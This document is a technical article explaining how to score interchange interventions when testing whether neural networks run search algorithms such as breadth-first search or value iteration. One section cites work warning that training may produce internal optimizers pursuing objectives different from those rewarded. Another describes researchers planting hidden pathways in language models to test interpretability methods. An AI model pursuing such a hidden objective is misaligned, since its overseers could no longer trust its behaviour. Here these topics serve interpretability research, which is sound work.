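# Scoring interchange interventions on the arrays used by search algorithms

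## Search algorithms, their arrays and the interchange test

A trained neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use constants, called weights, set by an automatic training process. Its makers can inspect every weight and every activation (the numbers the network computes between input and output) and still not know what procedure it follows. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to recover such procedures. They propose an algorithm that the network might be running, then test the proposal by changing the network's internal state. In an interchange intervention, they copy part of the state from one run of the network into another. If the proposal is right, the network should then behave as the algorithm does after the corresponding change.

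Much of the work with this test has studied algorithms whose inner variables each hold a single value, such as a running sum. Search algorithms, which find routes through mazes or sequences of moves that solve puzzles, keep their working state in arrays. For a maze, these arrays have an entry for every cell. After a swap, an array can be right in some cells and wrong in others, so the researcher has to decide how to score a partly correct array.

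### Breadth-first search and value iteration

Breadth-first search finds the shortest route from one starting point to every other point. In a maze, the points are the open cells, and each cell links to the open cells beside it. *Lecture 9* of an introductory MIT course on algorithms, by Demaine, Ku and Solomon, describes the search in levels, where level $L_i$ contains every point exactly $i$ steps from the start. To build $L_i$, the algorithm looks at the neighbours of each point in $L_{i-1}$ and adds every neighbour that appears in no earlier level, recording $i$ as its distance. The search ends when a level is empty. Points that still have no distance get $\infty$, since no path leads to them.

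Starting the search at the goal is convenient for guiding an agent towards it. On an open 3×3 grid with the goal in the top left corner, level 1 contains the top middle and middle left cells. Level 2 contains the diagonal from bottom left to top right, level 3 contains the middle right and bottom middle cells, and level 4 contains the bottom right corner.

The search keeps two arrays. The distance map has one number per cell. The frontier is the set of cells that the search has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a cell means looking through its neighbours. As an array, the frontier has a yes or a no for each cell. In the 3×3 case, it is a diagonal band that moves from the goal to the opposite corner while the distance map fills in behind it. The MIT version also stores each point's parent, the neighbour from which the search reached it, so that an agent can follow parents back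 to where the search started without using the distances. A "search array" here means any variable of a search algorithm with one entry per cell or node.

Value iteration comes from the theory of sequential decisions. The value of a cell is the total reward that the best possible behaviour collects from there onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts from a guess and improves it in sweeps over the whole grid. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, write the update as

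$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big]$$

Here $s$ is a cell, $a$ is a move, $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the move leads to cell $s'$. In an ordinary maze, a move from a given cell always leads to the same next cell, so the sum reduces to the value of that next cell.

Suppose entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. The first sweep gives the goal's two neighbours a value of 1. The second sweep gives 0.9 to the cells two steps away, the third gives 0.81 to the two cells three steps away, and the fourth gives 0.729 to the far corner. Further sweeps change nothing. The goal's value stays at 0 because the run ends there.

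```
distance map        value map
0   1   2           0     1      0.9
1   2   3           1     0.9    0.81
2   3   4           0.9   0.81   0.729
```

The two maps carry the same information, because away from the goal, a cell at distance $d$ has value $0.9^{d-1}$. Correct entries also spread from the goal in the same order, one step per level of breadth-first search or per sweep of value iteration. But breadth-first search writes each cell once, while value iteration recomputes every cell on every sweep. Value iteration also has more than one version. The textbook chapter artint.info's *9.5 Decision Processes* describes one with a separate array for each stage, of which only the current and previous arrays are needed, and an asynchronous one that updates cells one at a time, in any order, in a single array. Anyone who claims that a network runs value iteration has to specify which version.

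Choosing a move requires only a small part of a finished map. Tamar and colleagues point out that the full set of values encodes everything about the best plan, but the best move from a given cell depends only on the cells within one move of it. They used this to design a network with a built-in planning step. A repeated convolution layer (one that applies the same small filter at every position of a grid) performs the sweeps, and another component selects the entries for the agent's current position. The harder case is a network that nobody designed to search but that may have learned to.

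### Why it matters whether a network searches

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective represented inside it. They warn that training could turn a network into an optimizer whose objective differs from the one its training rewarded. Good behaviour during training does not show whether a network is an optimizer, because that depends on the algorithm inside it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) cite this concern in explaining why they reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

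They found evidence that the network plans, but not that it searches. They could decode a plan, meaning a sequence of future moves, from the network's activations, and altering the plan changed what the network did. They define search as generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They did not find the network doing this, though they had low confidence in this negative finding. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that a Sokoban agent with the same type of architecture forms internal plans, and that altering them steers the agent.

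*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory as the 2024 study, traced the plans to grid-shaped slices of the network's state called path channels. A high activation at a square means that the network will push a box there in that channel's direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts back paths that run into obstacles. On this evidence the team calls the network a learned optimizer. Path channels hold directions, so they resemble the parent array of breadth-first search more than its distance map.

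A model's ability to solve mazes is weak evidence that it uses any particular algorithm. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a solver with 18 weights that finds the path in every test maze of a benchmark of 30×30 mazes, each with a single solution. Its learned weights implement dead-end pruning, which starts with all open cells switched on and turns off the ones that lead nowhere. The solver never stores a distance, but someone who looked only at its answers could easily conclude that it runs breadth-first search.

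### Causal abstraction and the swap

Causal abstraction defines when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a complicated system. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm it supposedly runs is called the high-level model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm as a graph without loops whose nodes are computed in order, each from the nodes before it. With the algorithm in this form, one can work out on paper what happens when one node is set to the value it would have had on another input and the remaining nodes are computed as usual.

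An alignment map specifies which of the network's activations represent each high-level variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by giving each variable its own group of activations and a function that translates the group's state into a value of the variable. Any leftover activations represent no variable. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two agree. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) states this requirement in its most general form. Translating the network's values and then running the high-level operation must give the same result as running the matching operation in the network and then translating. Interchange interventions are one family of operations on which to check this.

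*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$, stores this sum at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and a source input, (4, 5, 6), then copies the activations at $L$ from the source run into the base run. In the high-level model, replacing the base's intermediate sum of 3 with the source's 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, so an answer of 12 from the network supports the hypothesis. If the answer were 15, $L$ would seem to carry all three source digits, and if it stayed at 6, the network would seem not to use the sum at $L$. A full proof needs agreement for every pair of base and source inputs, which for three digits means a million pairs, so researchers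 sample pairs in larger problems.

Training a small decoder, known as a probe, to read $x+y$ off the activations cannot replace the interchange test, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. In a trained network that plays Sokoban, a probe for the agent's future direction reached an F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy) of 72.3 out of 100, but when Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations to change what the probe read, the agent's action followed in only 7.1% of cases on average. Part of the gap may arise because channels for agent movement affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, as the later study found.

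Agreement is rarely perfect in practice, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For $M$ pairs of base input $b_i$ and source input $s_i$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) \,\big]$$

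where $\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)$ is the network's output on the base input with the source's activations at location $L$, $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)$ is the high-level model's output after the same swap of its variable $X$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues define it more generally as an average over whatever distribution of interventions the researcher picks. They add that if base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The choice of pairs is therefore part of the test.

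*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how much the alignment map matters. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. It computes $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher takes $h_1$ to stand for the first input and copies it from a source of (1, 1) into a base of (0, 1). After the matching swap, the high-level model has two 1s and answers True, but the network's sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers False.

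That is the only failure among the sixteen possible pairs, so swaps of $h_1$ earn an IIA of 15/16, or about 0.94, even though the alignment map is wrong. If the researcher first rotates the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates equal the two inputs, and every swap succeeds. A failed test can therefore mean that the algorithm, the alignment map or both are wrong, and a researcher who gives up after one map may discard a correct algorithm. In the 2023 paper, the team learned the rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks, and reached an IIA of 100% on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. To decide how high an IIA should count as a pass, researchers can look to benchmarks built around known algorithms.

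Researchers don't have to write the translation function for an intermediate variable by hand. They can run the network and the high-level model on the same input and pair the network's activations with the variable's value in the model. Every state they copy then comes from a real run, so they know which value it is supposed to represent. The pairs also expose some bad hypotheses early. If two mazes produce identical activations at the chosen location but have different distance maps, that location cannot hold the distance map.

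### A 3×3 example

Nearly everything that follows can be explained with one small example, a 3×3 grid with no walls and the agent in the top middle cell. The high-level model first computes the distance map by breadth-first search from the goal, then moves the agent to the neighbouring cell with the lowest distance. The goal is in the top left cell in the base input and the top right cell in the source input.

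```
base (goal top left)      source (goal top right)
0   1   2                 2   1   0
1   2   3                 3   2   1
2   3   4                 4   3   2
```

The agent's neighbours are the cells to its left and right and the centre cell below. In the base map they read 0, 2 and 2, so the agent moves left. In the source map they read 2, 0 and 2, so it moves right. The interchange intervention puts the source map into the base run. The high-level model's output is then a move right, although the base input still shows the goal on the left. A network that picks its move directly from the picture, without using the swapped values, would still move left. The middle column reads 1, 2, 3 in both maps, so the swap should change only the other six cells.

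### What counts as a match

With the adding network, a researcher can learn nearly everything from one yes-or-no comparison. The intermediate sum is a single number, and any change to it changes the output. If the location had held 8 instead of 9, the answer would have been 11 instead of 12. A yes-or-no comparison also suits a variable that is only ever true or false, because such a variable can't be nearly right.

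Each distance map here has nine entries, but the move depends only on which of three entries is smallest. Comparing moves therefore leaves most of the map unchecked. Comparing whole maps treats a small error in a far corner the same as a completely wrong map.

The theory does not determine which of these to use. A high-level variable can take any kind of value, so a researcher can treat the map as nine variables or merge them into one. Values can also be merged, for instance by treating all maps that send the agent right as the same. For approximate agreement, Geiger and colleagues let the user choose the measure of similarity. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 when the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. For a search array, a researcher could equally require every cell to be correct, measure the share of correct cells, or check only the next move.

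Suppose the researcher makes the swap and then decodes the map at a later layer of the network, where the correct result would be the source map. Three possible readings:

| Map decoded after the swap | Correct cells | Move it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 1 0 / 3 2 1 / 4 3 **3** | 8 of 9 | right |
| 2 1 **2** / 3 2 1 / 4 3 2 | 8 of 9 | three-way tie |
| **3 2 1** / **4 3 2** / **5 4 3** | 0 of 9 | right |

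The first two maps each contain a single error. The one in the far corner doesn't affect the next move, but the one beside the agent removes any reason to go right. The third map is wrong in every cell and still sends the agent in the correct direction. It is the source map with 1 added to every cell, as if the network had numbered the goal 1 and counted up from there. It is debatable whether the error is in the network or in the researcher's decoding.

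## Choosing what to swap and where to read the result

Suppose a researcher copies the source map into the 3×3 base run and then decodes the map at that same location. The activations there now come from the source run, so the decoder returns the source map even if the rest of the network never uses that location. A perfect score would show only that the copying worked. To test whether the network uses the map, the researcher has to decode activations that the network recomputes after the swap.

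*Emergent World Representations* (2022) addresses the same problem in Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers altered the network's activations until a probe decoded a board with one tile changed. Because they had chosen the edit to produce that output, the probe could not show whether the edit had worked, so they checked whether the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board.

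### Places to read the array

The easiest place to read the result is a later copy of the array. In many networks, each layer adds its result to a running state instead of replacing it, so a map can pass through several layers unchanged. If the source map is still present in a later layer, the network has not overwritten it but may not have used it either.

Reading the array after one more step of the algorithm is more demanding, because the network has to compute something from the swapped values. For value iteration in an ordinary maze, the high-level model predicts

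$$V^{\text{swap}}_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R_b(s,a) + \gamma\, V^{\text{source}}_n(s'_b) \Big]$$

Here $V^{\text{source}}_n$ is the value map from the source run. The reward $R_b$ and the next cell $s'_b$ come from the base maze, since the researcher swapped only the value map. With the finished source map in the 3×3 example, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a run that ends on entering the goal, the next two sweeps give:

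```
swapped in               after one sweep          after two sweeps
0.9    1     0           0      1     0.9         0     1     0.9
0.81   0.9   1           1      0.9   0.81        1     0.9   0.81
0.729  0.81  0.9         0.729  0.81  0.9         0.9   0.81  0.729
```

After one sweep the top two rows match the base map, and after two sweeps the whole map does. The swap disappears because the goal's location is set by the rewards, not the value map, and the rewards still place it at the top left. A researcher who expected to find the source map would conclude that the network was not running value iteration, even though it was running it perfectly.

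Swapping the rewards along with the values solves this problem, but the finished source map then stays the same under further sweeps, so a network that merely copied the map forward would give the same reading as one that computed it. An unfinished map is better because it can distinguish copying from computing. After two sweeps of the source run, the middle left and bottom middle cells still hold 0. The third sweep should raise both to 0.81, while copying would leave them at 0.

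Some trained maze solvers erase swaps in this way. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) studied networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Some of these networks have recall, meaning they receive the maze again at every iteration. After 50 iterations, the researchers replaced each network's internal features with those from solving a different maze. The networks with recall returned to near-perfect accuracy, and those without it could not recover. So reading the result late in a network with recall can make an effective swap look as if it had no effect. The recovery does not identify the algorithm, since any procedure that keeps correcting itself against the maze would also recover.

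Some networks output an array, so the researcher doesn't need to build a decoder. The networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) output a map of the cells on the best path at every iteration. In one example, the map showed two routes at iteration 4 and the correct path at iteration 7, but a few pixels had flipped by iteration 9. The researcher should therefore choose the iteration in advance, to avoid picking the one that best supports the hypothesis. The high-level model also needs a rule that turns distances into a path, so that its output can be compared with the map.

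However, an error in an output cell can come from a neighbouring cell's state. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) examined a maze network whose final layers combine each cell with its neighbours in 3×3 patches. When the researchers froze a pixel's internal state as soon as its answer had arrived, the output for that pixel still changed later in 2.9% of cases. Delaying the freeze by four iterations reduced this to 0.3%.

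The remaining option is to read the result from the network's move. This needs no decoder, and it is the only one of these readings that shows whether the network acts on the map. However, it gives the least information about the map's contents.

Whichever reading the researcher picks, the swap has to come after the network has computed the array and before it has finished using it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tried swaps at every layer of several language models, using pairs of texts with different correct next words. At layers 0 to 2, the output never followed the source. At the best layer, it did in 92–98% of cases for models above 160 million parameters. A swap can also come too late. *MetaOthello* (2026) converted a network's activations from classic Othello to a variant called Iago. Conversions at layers 1 to 7 worked about equally well throughout a game, because the remaining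 layers processed the new state normally. Conversion at layer 8, the last layer, only relabelled the output and worked less well as the game went on.

### The read-out and its ceiling

If the network does not output the array, the researcher needs a read-out, which is a decoder from activations to array entries. The decoder is trained to predict each entry of the high-level model's array from the network's activations on the same maze. The researcher should train it only on runs without swaps and keep it fixed afterward.

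A decoder that keeps training on swapped runs can hide the network's failures. Suppose that after every swap the network produces the source map with 1 added to each cell. A decoder trained on those runs would learn to subtract 1 and output a perfect map. A decoder trained only on unaltered runs and then frozen would subtract 1 only if the shift also appeared in those runs, where it would be a harmless convention. If the shift appears only after swaps, it remains visible in the frozen decoder's output.

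The read-out should also be simple. An elaborate one could compute the distances itself from the walls and goal encoded in the activations, producing a distance map that the network never computed. Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes on the activations of individual squares, which can do little of that computation. But even a simple probe can rely on correlations in the training mazes. For example, if the goal is usually in the top right, a cell's position predicts much of its distance.

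In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) guarded against both kinds of contamination in a language model. They used 40% of their sentences to train the probes that guided the interventions, another 40% to train the validation probes that checked the result, and the last 20% for testing. They also subsampled the validation probes' training data to make the property of interest independent of a second property that often accompanied it. For mazes, the equivalent is to spread the goals and the walls evenly.

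Canby and colleagues applied their validation probes directly to the altered activations, which is legitimate because they were checking the intervention itself. They measured how fully the new value had replaced the old one (completeness) and how little other properties had changed (selectivity). No method they tried did well on both at every layer. The same check is useful when a swap replaces only some of the activations at a location, since the base map may still be recoverable from the rest.

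Before examining any swap, the researcher should measure the read-out's accuracy on unaltered runs held out from its training. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), for example, holds out a random 20% of each data split to report probe accuracy. This accuracy is the practical ceiling on the swap scores. Mistakes by both the network and the decoder lower it, which is appropriate because both will recur after a swap.

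Each score needs its own ceiling. If a read-out gets 99% of cells right and its errors are independent, it gets all nine cells of a 3×3 map right in about 91% of runs, so an exact-match score of 0.91 is as good as the experiment can show. For the move, the ceiling is the share of unaltered runs in which the network makes the same move as the high-level model. These ceilings are approximate. A swap can put the network into unusual states that the read-out decodes less well, so a score below the ceiling can come from the read-out rather than the network.

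### Whole arrays, blocks and single cells

Swapping the whole array is the simplest choice. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did something close to this with a network that steers a mouse towards cheese. They found that 11 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16×16 grid of activations, tracked the cheese's location. They copied all 11 from one maze into another, and in their examples the network often behaved as if the cheese had moved.

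They also tried the smallest edit, setting one activation in one channel to a large positive value. This often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the typical probability of each move along the direct path to the target, averaged over all targets. In 13×13 mazes, this average was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either kind of edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

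A swap can fail when the alignment map covers only one of several copies of the value being swapped. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes this problem in Othello-GPT. Editing the board at the latest position in the sequence leaves the original board in the activations for earlier positions, where later layers can still use it. Repeating the edit at several layers gave a higher success rate.

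Block swaps allow a more local test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) uses images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square, where the top left digit determines which of the others is the answer. The paper divides an early layer into quadrants, assigns one to each digit, and trains the network so that swapping a quadrant has the same effect as swapping its digit in the high-level model. This did not work in layers closer to the output. In the early layer, it worked only if each quadrant lined up with its digit's position in the image, probably because convolutions keep information near where it came from.

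They also copied states between different quadrants. IIA on the test images was 94.85% when training included these swaps and 16.88% when it didn't. The equivalent in a distance map would be to copy the state for "3" from one cell to another, which tests whether all cells use the same code.

Swapping one cell at a time assumes that each cell has its own activations, which is at best roughly true in a convolutional network. In Sokoban networks, for instance, editing the activations at one square leaves conflicting information at the others.

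### Arrays that no run would contain

Partial swaps can also combine entries that do not belong together. Copying only the right column of the source map into the base run gives the map on the left below, and copying only the bottom left cell gives the one on the right.

```
right column swapped      bottom left cell swapped
0   1   0                 0   1   2
1   2   1                 1   2   3
2   3   2                 4   3   4
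```

The left-hand map would be correct for a maze with goals in both top corners, but a search from a single goal never produces it. The agent in the top middle has a 0 on either side, so the high-level model needs a tie-breaking rule before it can predict a move. The right-hand map is not a distance map for any set of goals, because neighbouring open cells can differ by at most 1 and here a 4 is directly below a 1.

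A swap that creates an impossible array can still distinguish two algorithms that end with the same map on every ordinary maze. If the swap changes a 2 to a 4, breadth-first search should leave the 4 in place, because it writes each cell once. An algorithm that repeatedly sets every cell except the goal to one more than its lowest neighbour would restore the 2 on the next sweep.

Whether such a mixture is a fair test depends on how the hypothesis divides up the array. In the framework of Geiger and colleagues, the alignment translates only activations that some input produces. If the hypothesis treats the whole map as one variable, a mixed map has no translation, so there is no prediction to score. If it treats each cell as its own variable, any combination is allowed because every entry occurs in some run. The researcher then has to say what the algorithm does with combinations it would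 never create by itself.

Swapping the whole array can also cause contradictions if the two mazes have different walls. Suppose the base maze has a wall in the top right cell, where the source maze has its goal. The swapped map puts a 0 inside the wall. A high-level model that moves to the lowest neighbour would send the agent into the wall. One that compares only open neighbours would have a tie between the 2 on the left and the 2 below. The two models never differ on unaltered mazes, because walls hold $\infty$ there. The easiest fix is to give the base and source the same walls, move only the goal, and vary the walls between pairs.

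### Activations the network never meets

Even if the swapped array makes sense, the swap may push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose two activations normally stay within a circle of radius $r$. One run puts them at $(r, 0)$ relative to the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Taking one coordinate from each run can give $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, so if researchers make enough partial swaps, some will land outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues also observed this in practice with all three of the common intervention methods they examined.

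Often this does no harm, because later layers do not respond to the unusual part. But the swap can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway may happen to give the predicted answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, made sure they stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and then let an automatic method search for an alignment map. When the planted pathways were of types that pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the method's successful swaps on a gendered-pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways.

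On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far the swapped activations lay from ordinary ones identified misleading successes less well than chance. A better test was to repeat the swap while holding later units within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on an abnormal pathway. Abnormal pathways that kept every unit within its normal range were harder to detect.

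In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps showed this kind of abnormal dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% for one deliberately restricted search on a grammar task. These are language models, so the rates may not carry over to maze solvers, but the check would work there. Replacing a layer's full state is safer than replacing a few coordinates, because the full state occurred in the source run. However, if later layers also receive the base maze by another route, they will still receive a new combination of inputs.

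### Informative pairs

A pair of base and source inputs is informative only if the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the result being scored. On any other pair, a network unaffected by the swap gets a perfect score.

The 3×3 pair is informative for the move and for the six cells outside the middle column. If the agent is instead in the top right corner, the base goal stays in the top left, and the source goal moves to the top middle, all nine distances change, but the agent should go left in both cases. This second pair is therefore informative for every cell but not for the move.

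Whether a pair is informative also depends on the hypothesis. Take the original agent and goals, and suppose the hypothesis is that the network keeps a value map. If the researcher swaps only that map, the base rewards still give 1 for going left, while going down is worth 0.81 and going right 0. The predicted move stays left, so the pair is uninformative for the move unless the rewards are swapped too.

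Mini and colleagues show how uninformative pairs can serve as a control. In 200 mazes, they looked at the square where the path to the cheese split from the path to the top right corner, where the cheese had been in training. Copying the 11 channels from another maze changed the network's preferred move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 11% should have been close to zero. The 40% is harder to interpret because it counts any change of move, and a new cheese location does not always require one.

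The researcher should select pairs using the high-level model, before seeing how the network responds to any swap. The researcher can reasonably drop pairs for which the high-level model predicts a tie, and mazes that the network fails without intervention, as Liu and Chen did with prompts their models got wrong. Geiger and colleagues balanced the answers in their 2023 datasets. With mazes, that means making each direction the predicted move equally often, so that a network that tends to go right doesn't score higher for it.

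### Five imperfect responses

This example uses the original 3×3 pair, with the agent in the top middle. The intervention swaps the whole distance map, and a frozen read-out is applied to a later copy. The correct response is the source map and a move to the right. The table lists five incorrect responses, with the wrong cells in bold.

| Response | Map decoded after the swap | Move |
|---|---|---|
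| One wrong cell | 2 1 0 / 3 2 1 / **3** 3 2 | right |
| Swap ignored | **0** 1 **2** / **1** 2 **3** / **2** 3 **4** | left |
| All values doubled | **4** **2** 0 / **6** **4** **2** / **8** **6** **4** | right |
| Only nearby cells updated | 2 1 0 / **1** 2 **3** / **2** 3 **4** | right |
| Correct map not used | 2 1 0 / 3 2 1 / 4 3 2 | left |

A single wrong cell could come from an error in the network or in the read-out, and the read-out's ceiling indicates how often to expect read-out errors. If the swap has no effect, the network may have recomputed the map from the base maze, or it may store the map it uses somewhere else.

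Doubling all the values preserves their order, so the agent still goes the right way. Since the read-out learned its scale from ordinary runs, the swap must have either changed how the network represents distance or put the network into a state that the read-out decodes incorrectly.

In the fourth response, the network changes only the agent's cell and its three neighbours to the new values. The other five cells, which the agent doesn't need for its next move, keep their base values. The result is another map that no search would produce, with a 3 directly below the goal's 0.

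In the last response, the map is perfect, but the network chooses its move by some other means. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) deliberately built ten networks with this flaw, for a version of the task with four handwritten digits. One internal bit learned to encode correctly whether the pointer digit was large or small, but the network computed its output without using that bit, reading the pointer through a separate encoder instead.

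## Exact match on the whole array

The exact-match score is the share of interventions after which every cell of the array is correct. Let $A_i$ be the array that the high-level model predicts after the $i$-th swap, and $\hat{A}_i$ the array that the read-out decodes from the network. Over $M$ swaps,

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \hat{A}_i(c) = A_i(c) \ \text{for every cell } c \,\big]$$

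This is IIA with the whole array as the output.

Exact match tests whether the cells are all right after the same swap, which no average over cells can show. Suppose two cells are each right after 90% of swaps. Both are right after 81% of swaps if their errors are independent, and after 90% if their errors always coincide.

This matters for a search because the algorithm computes each cell from its neighbours. Suppose the bottom left cell of the source map holds 0 instead of 4, and the network then sets every cell except the goal to one more than its lowest neighbour:

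```
one wrong cell      after one sweep
2   1   0           2   1   0
3   2   1           1   2   1
0   3   2           4   1   2
```

The corner recovers, but both cells beside it now hold 1 instead of 3.

Of the five imperfect responses to the 3×3 swap, only the one with a correct but unused map passes. The other four have 1, 6, 8 and 4 wrong cells, and all score 0. The score is a poor guide to behaviour here. The high-level model predicts a move to the right, which the agent makes in three of the four failures but not in the response that passes, where it moves left.

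A clear benefit of this strictness is that a network whose map stays at its base values scores 0 on every pair where at least one cell should change, however many cells the two maps share.

### What counts as equal

Before computing the score, the researcher has to define when two arrays are equal. For a frontier, this depends on the version of the algorithm. *Optimal In-place Algorithms for Basic Graph Problems* (2019) distinguishes ordered breadth-first search, which keeps the frontier in a queue and expands points in the order it reached them, from unordered breadth-first search, which finishes each level before starting the next but can expand the points within a level in any order. *A tie-break model for graph search* (2015) reserves the name breadth-first search for the queue version and calls the looser one layered search. A claim that a network "runs breadth-first search" could therefore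 mean either version.

In the source run of the 3×3 example, level 2 contains the top left, centre and bottom right cells. This frontier has one correct value as a set but four possible values as a queue, depending on the order in which the search checks neighbours. The two orders that put the centre last are impossible because the centre touches both level 1 cells, so the search finds it while expanding the first one.

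A queue can also hold cells from two levels at once. After the search has expanded the top middle cell but not the middle right one, the queue contains one cell at distance 1 and two at distance 2. A search that advances a whole level at a time never stores that combination. The researcher therefore has to specify how far the high-level model advances between recorded states. The benchmark in *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (2024), for instance, records the queue and the node that the search has just taken from it.

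Ties cause a similar problem for parents, though not for distances. With the goal in the top right, four cells of the open 3×3 grid have two neighbours that are one step closer to it, so $2^4 = 16$ parent arrays all give shortest routes. If the high-level model breaks ties by going up and the network breaks them by going right, exact match on the parents is 0 even though the network's search is correct. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), which trains networks to carry out graph algorithms, accepts any breadth-first tree whose depths match the true ones. After a swap, a researcher could likewise accept any parent array in which each parent is one step closer to the goal on the high-level model's map. But if the hypothesis includes a tie-breaking rule, only the array that follows the rule should count.

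Real-valued maps need a tolerance, because a decoder will almost never output exactly 0.81. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) lets the analyst choose how to measure the distance between two states, but notes that the choice makes a crucial difference. In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), for a task in which networks predict numbers, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues accept any prediction within 0.05 times the standard deviation of the targets from its own target.

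A fixed tolerance of 0.05 would work badly on a value map with $\gamma = 0.9$, because the gap between the values for successive distances shrinks by a tenth with every step from the goal. Cells one and two steps away have values of 1 and 0.9, but cells eight and nine steps away have values of 0.478 and 0.430, so a cell at distance 8 would pass with the value for distance 9. Converting values to distances and rounding to the nearest whole number avoids this.

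With a tolerance, a map passes if every cell is within that tolerance. Exact match therefore scores each array by its worst cell, then averages the scores across interventions. Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2019 framework takes the worst case across interventions as well.

Of the five responses, the doubled map would fail under any reasonable tolerance. It would pass if the hypothesis claimed only that the network ranks cells by distance. The researcher should state that weaker hypothesis before the test instead of adopting it after the stronger one fails.

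Finally, unreachable cells hold $\infty$ in a distance map, which a decoder trained to output ordinary numbers cannot produce. One solution is to replace $\infty$ with a number too large to be a real distance, such as the number of cells in the grid. Another is to decode reachability as a separate yes-or-no array, which is how *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* and *Tackling GNARLy Problems* record it. In the latter, every node begins as its own parent, so a node that the search never reaches keeps pointing to itself, and the separate array makes its status explicit. On the value map in the 3×3 example, the goal holds 0, as an unreachable cell would, so converting values to distances requires a rule for telling them apart.

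Whatever definition the researcher adopts, the read-out's ceiling on unaltered runs has to use it as well.

### How array size affects the score

If each cell is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all $m$ cells are right with probability $p^m$. At 99% per cell, that probability is $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$ for a 3×3 grid and $0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$ for an 8×8 grid.

If errors are not independent, the score can be much higher or lower. Suppose 100 swaps on an 8×8 grid give 6,400 decoded cells, of which 64 (1%) are wrong. If all 64 are in the same map, the other 99 maps are perfect and the score is 0.99. If each is in a different map, only 36 maps are perfect and the score is 0.36.

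The same reasoning gives bounds for any grid. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong cells and $F$ the share of maps with at least one wrong cell. A map that fails has at least one wrong cell and at most $m$, so the share of its cells that are wrong lies between $1/m$ and 1. Maps that pass contribute nothing. Averaging over all maps gives

$$\frac{F}{m} \le \varepsilon \le F$$

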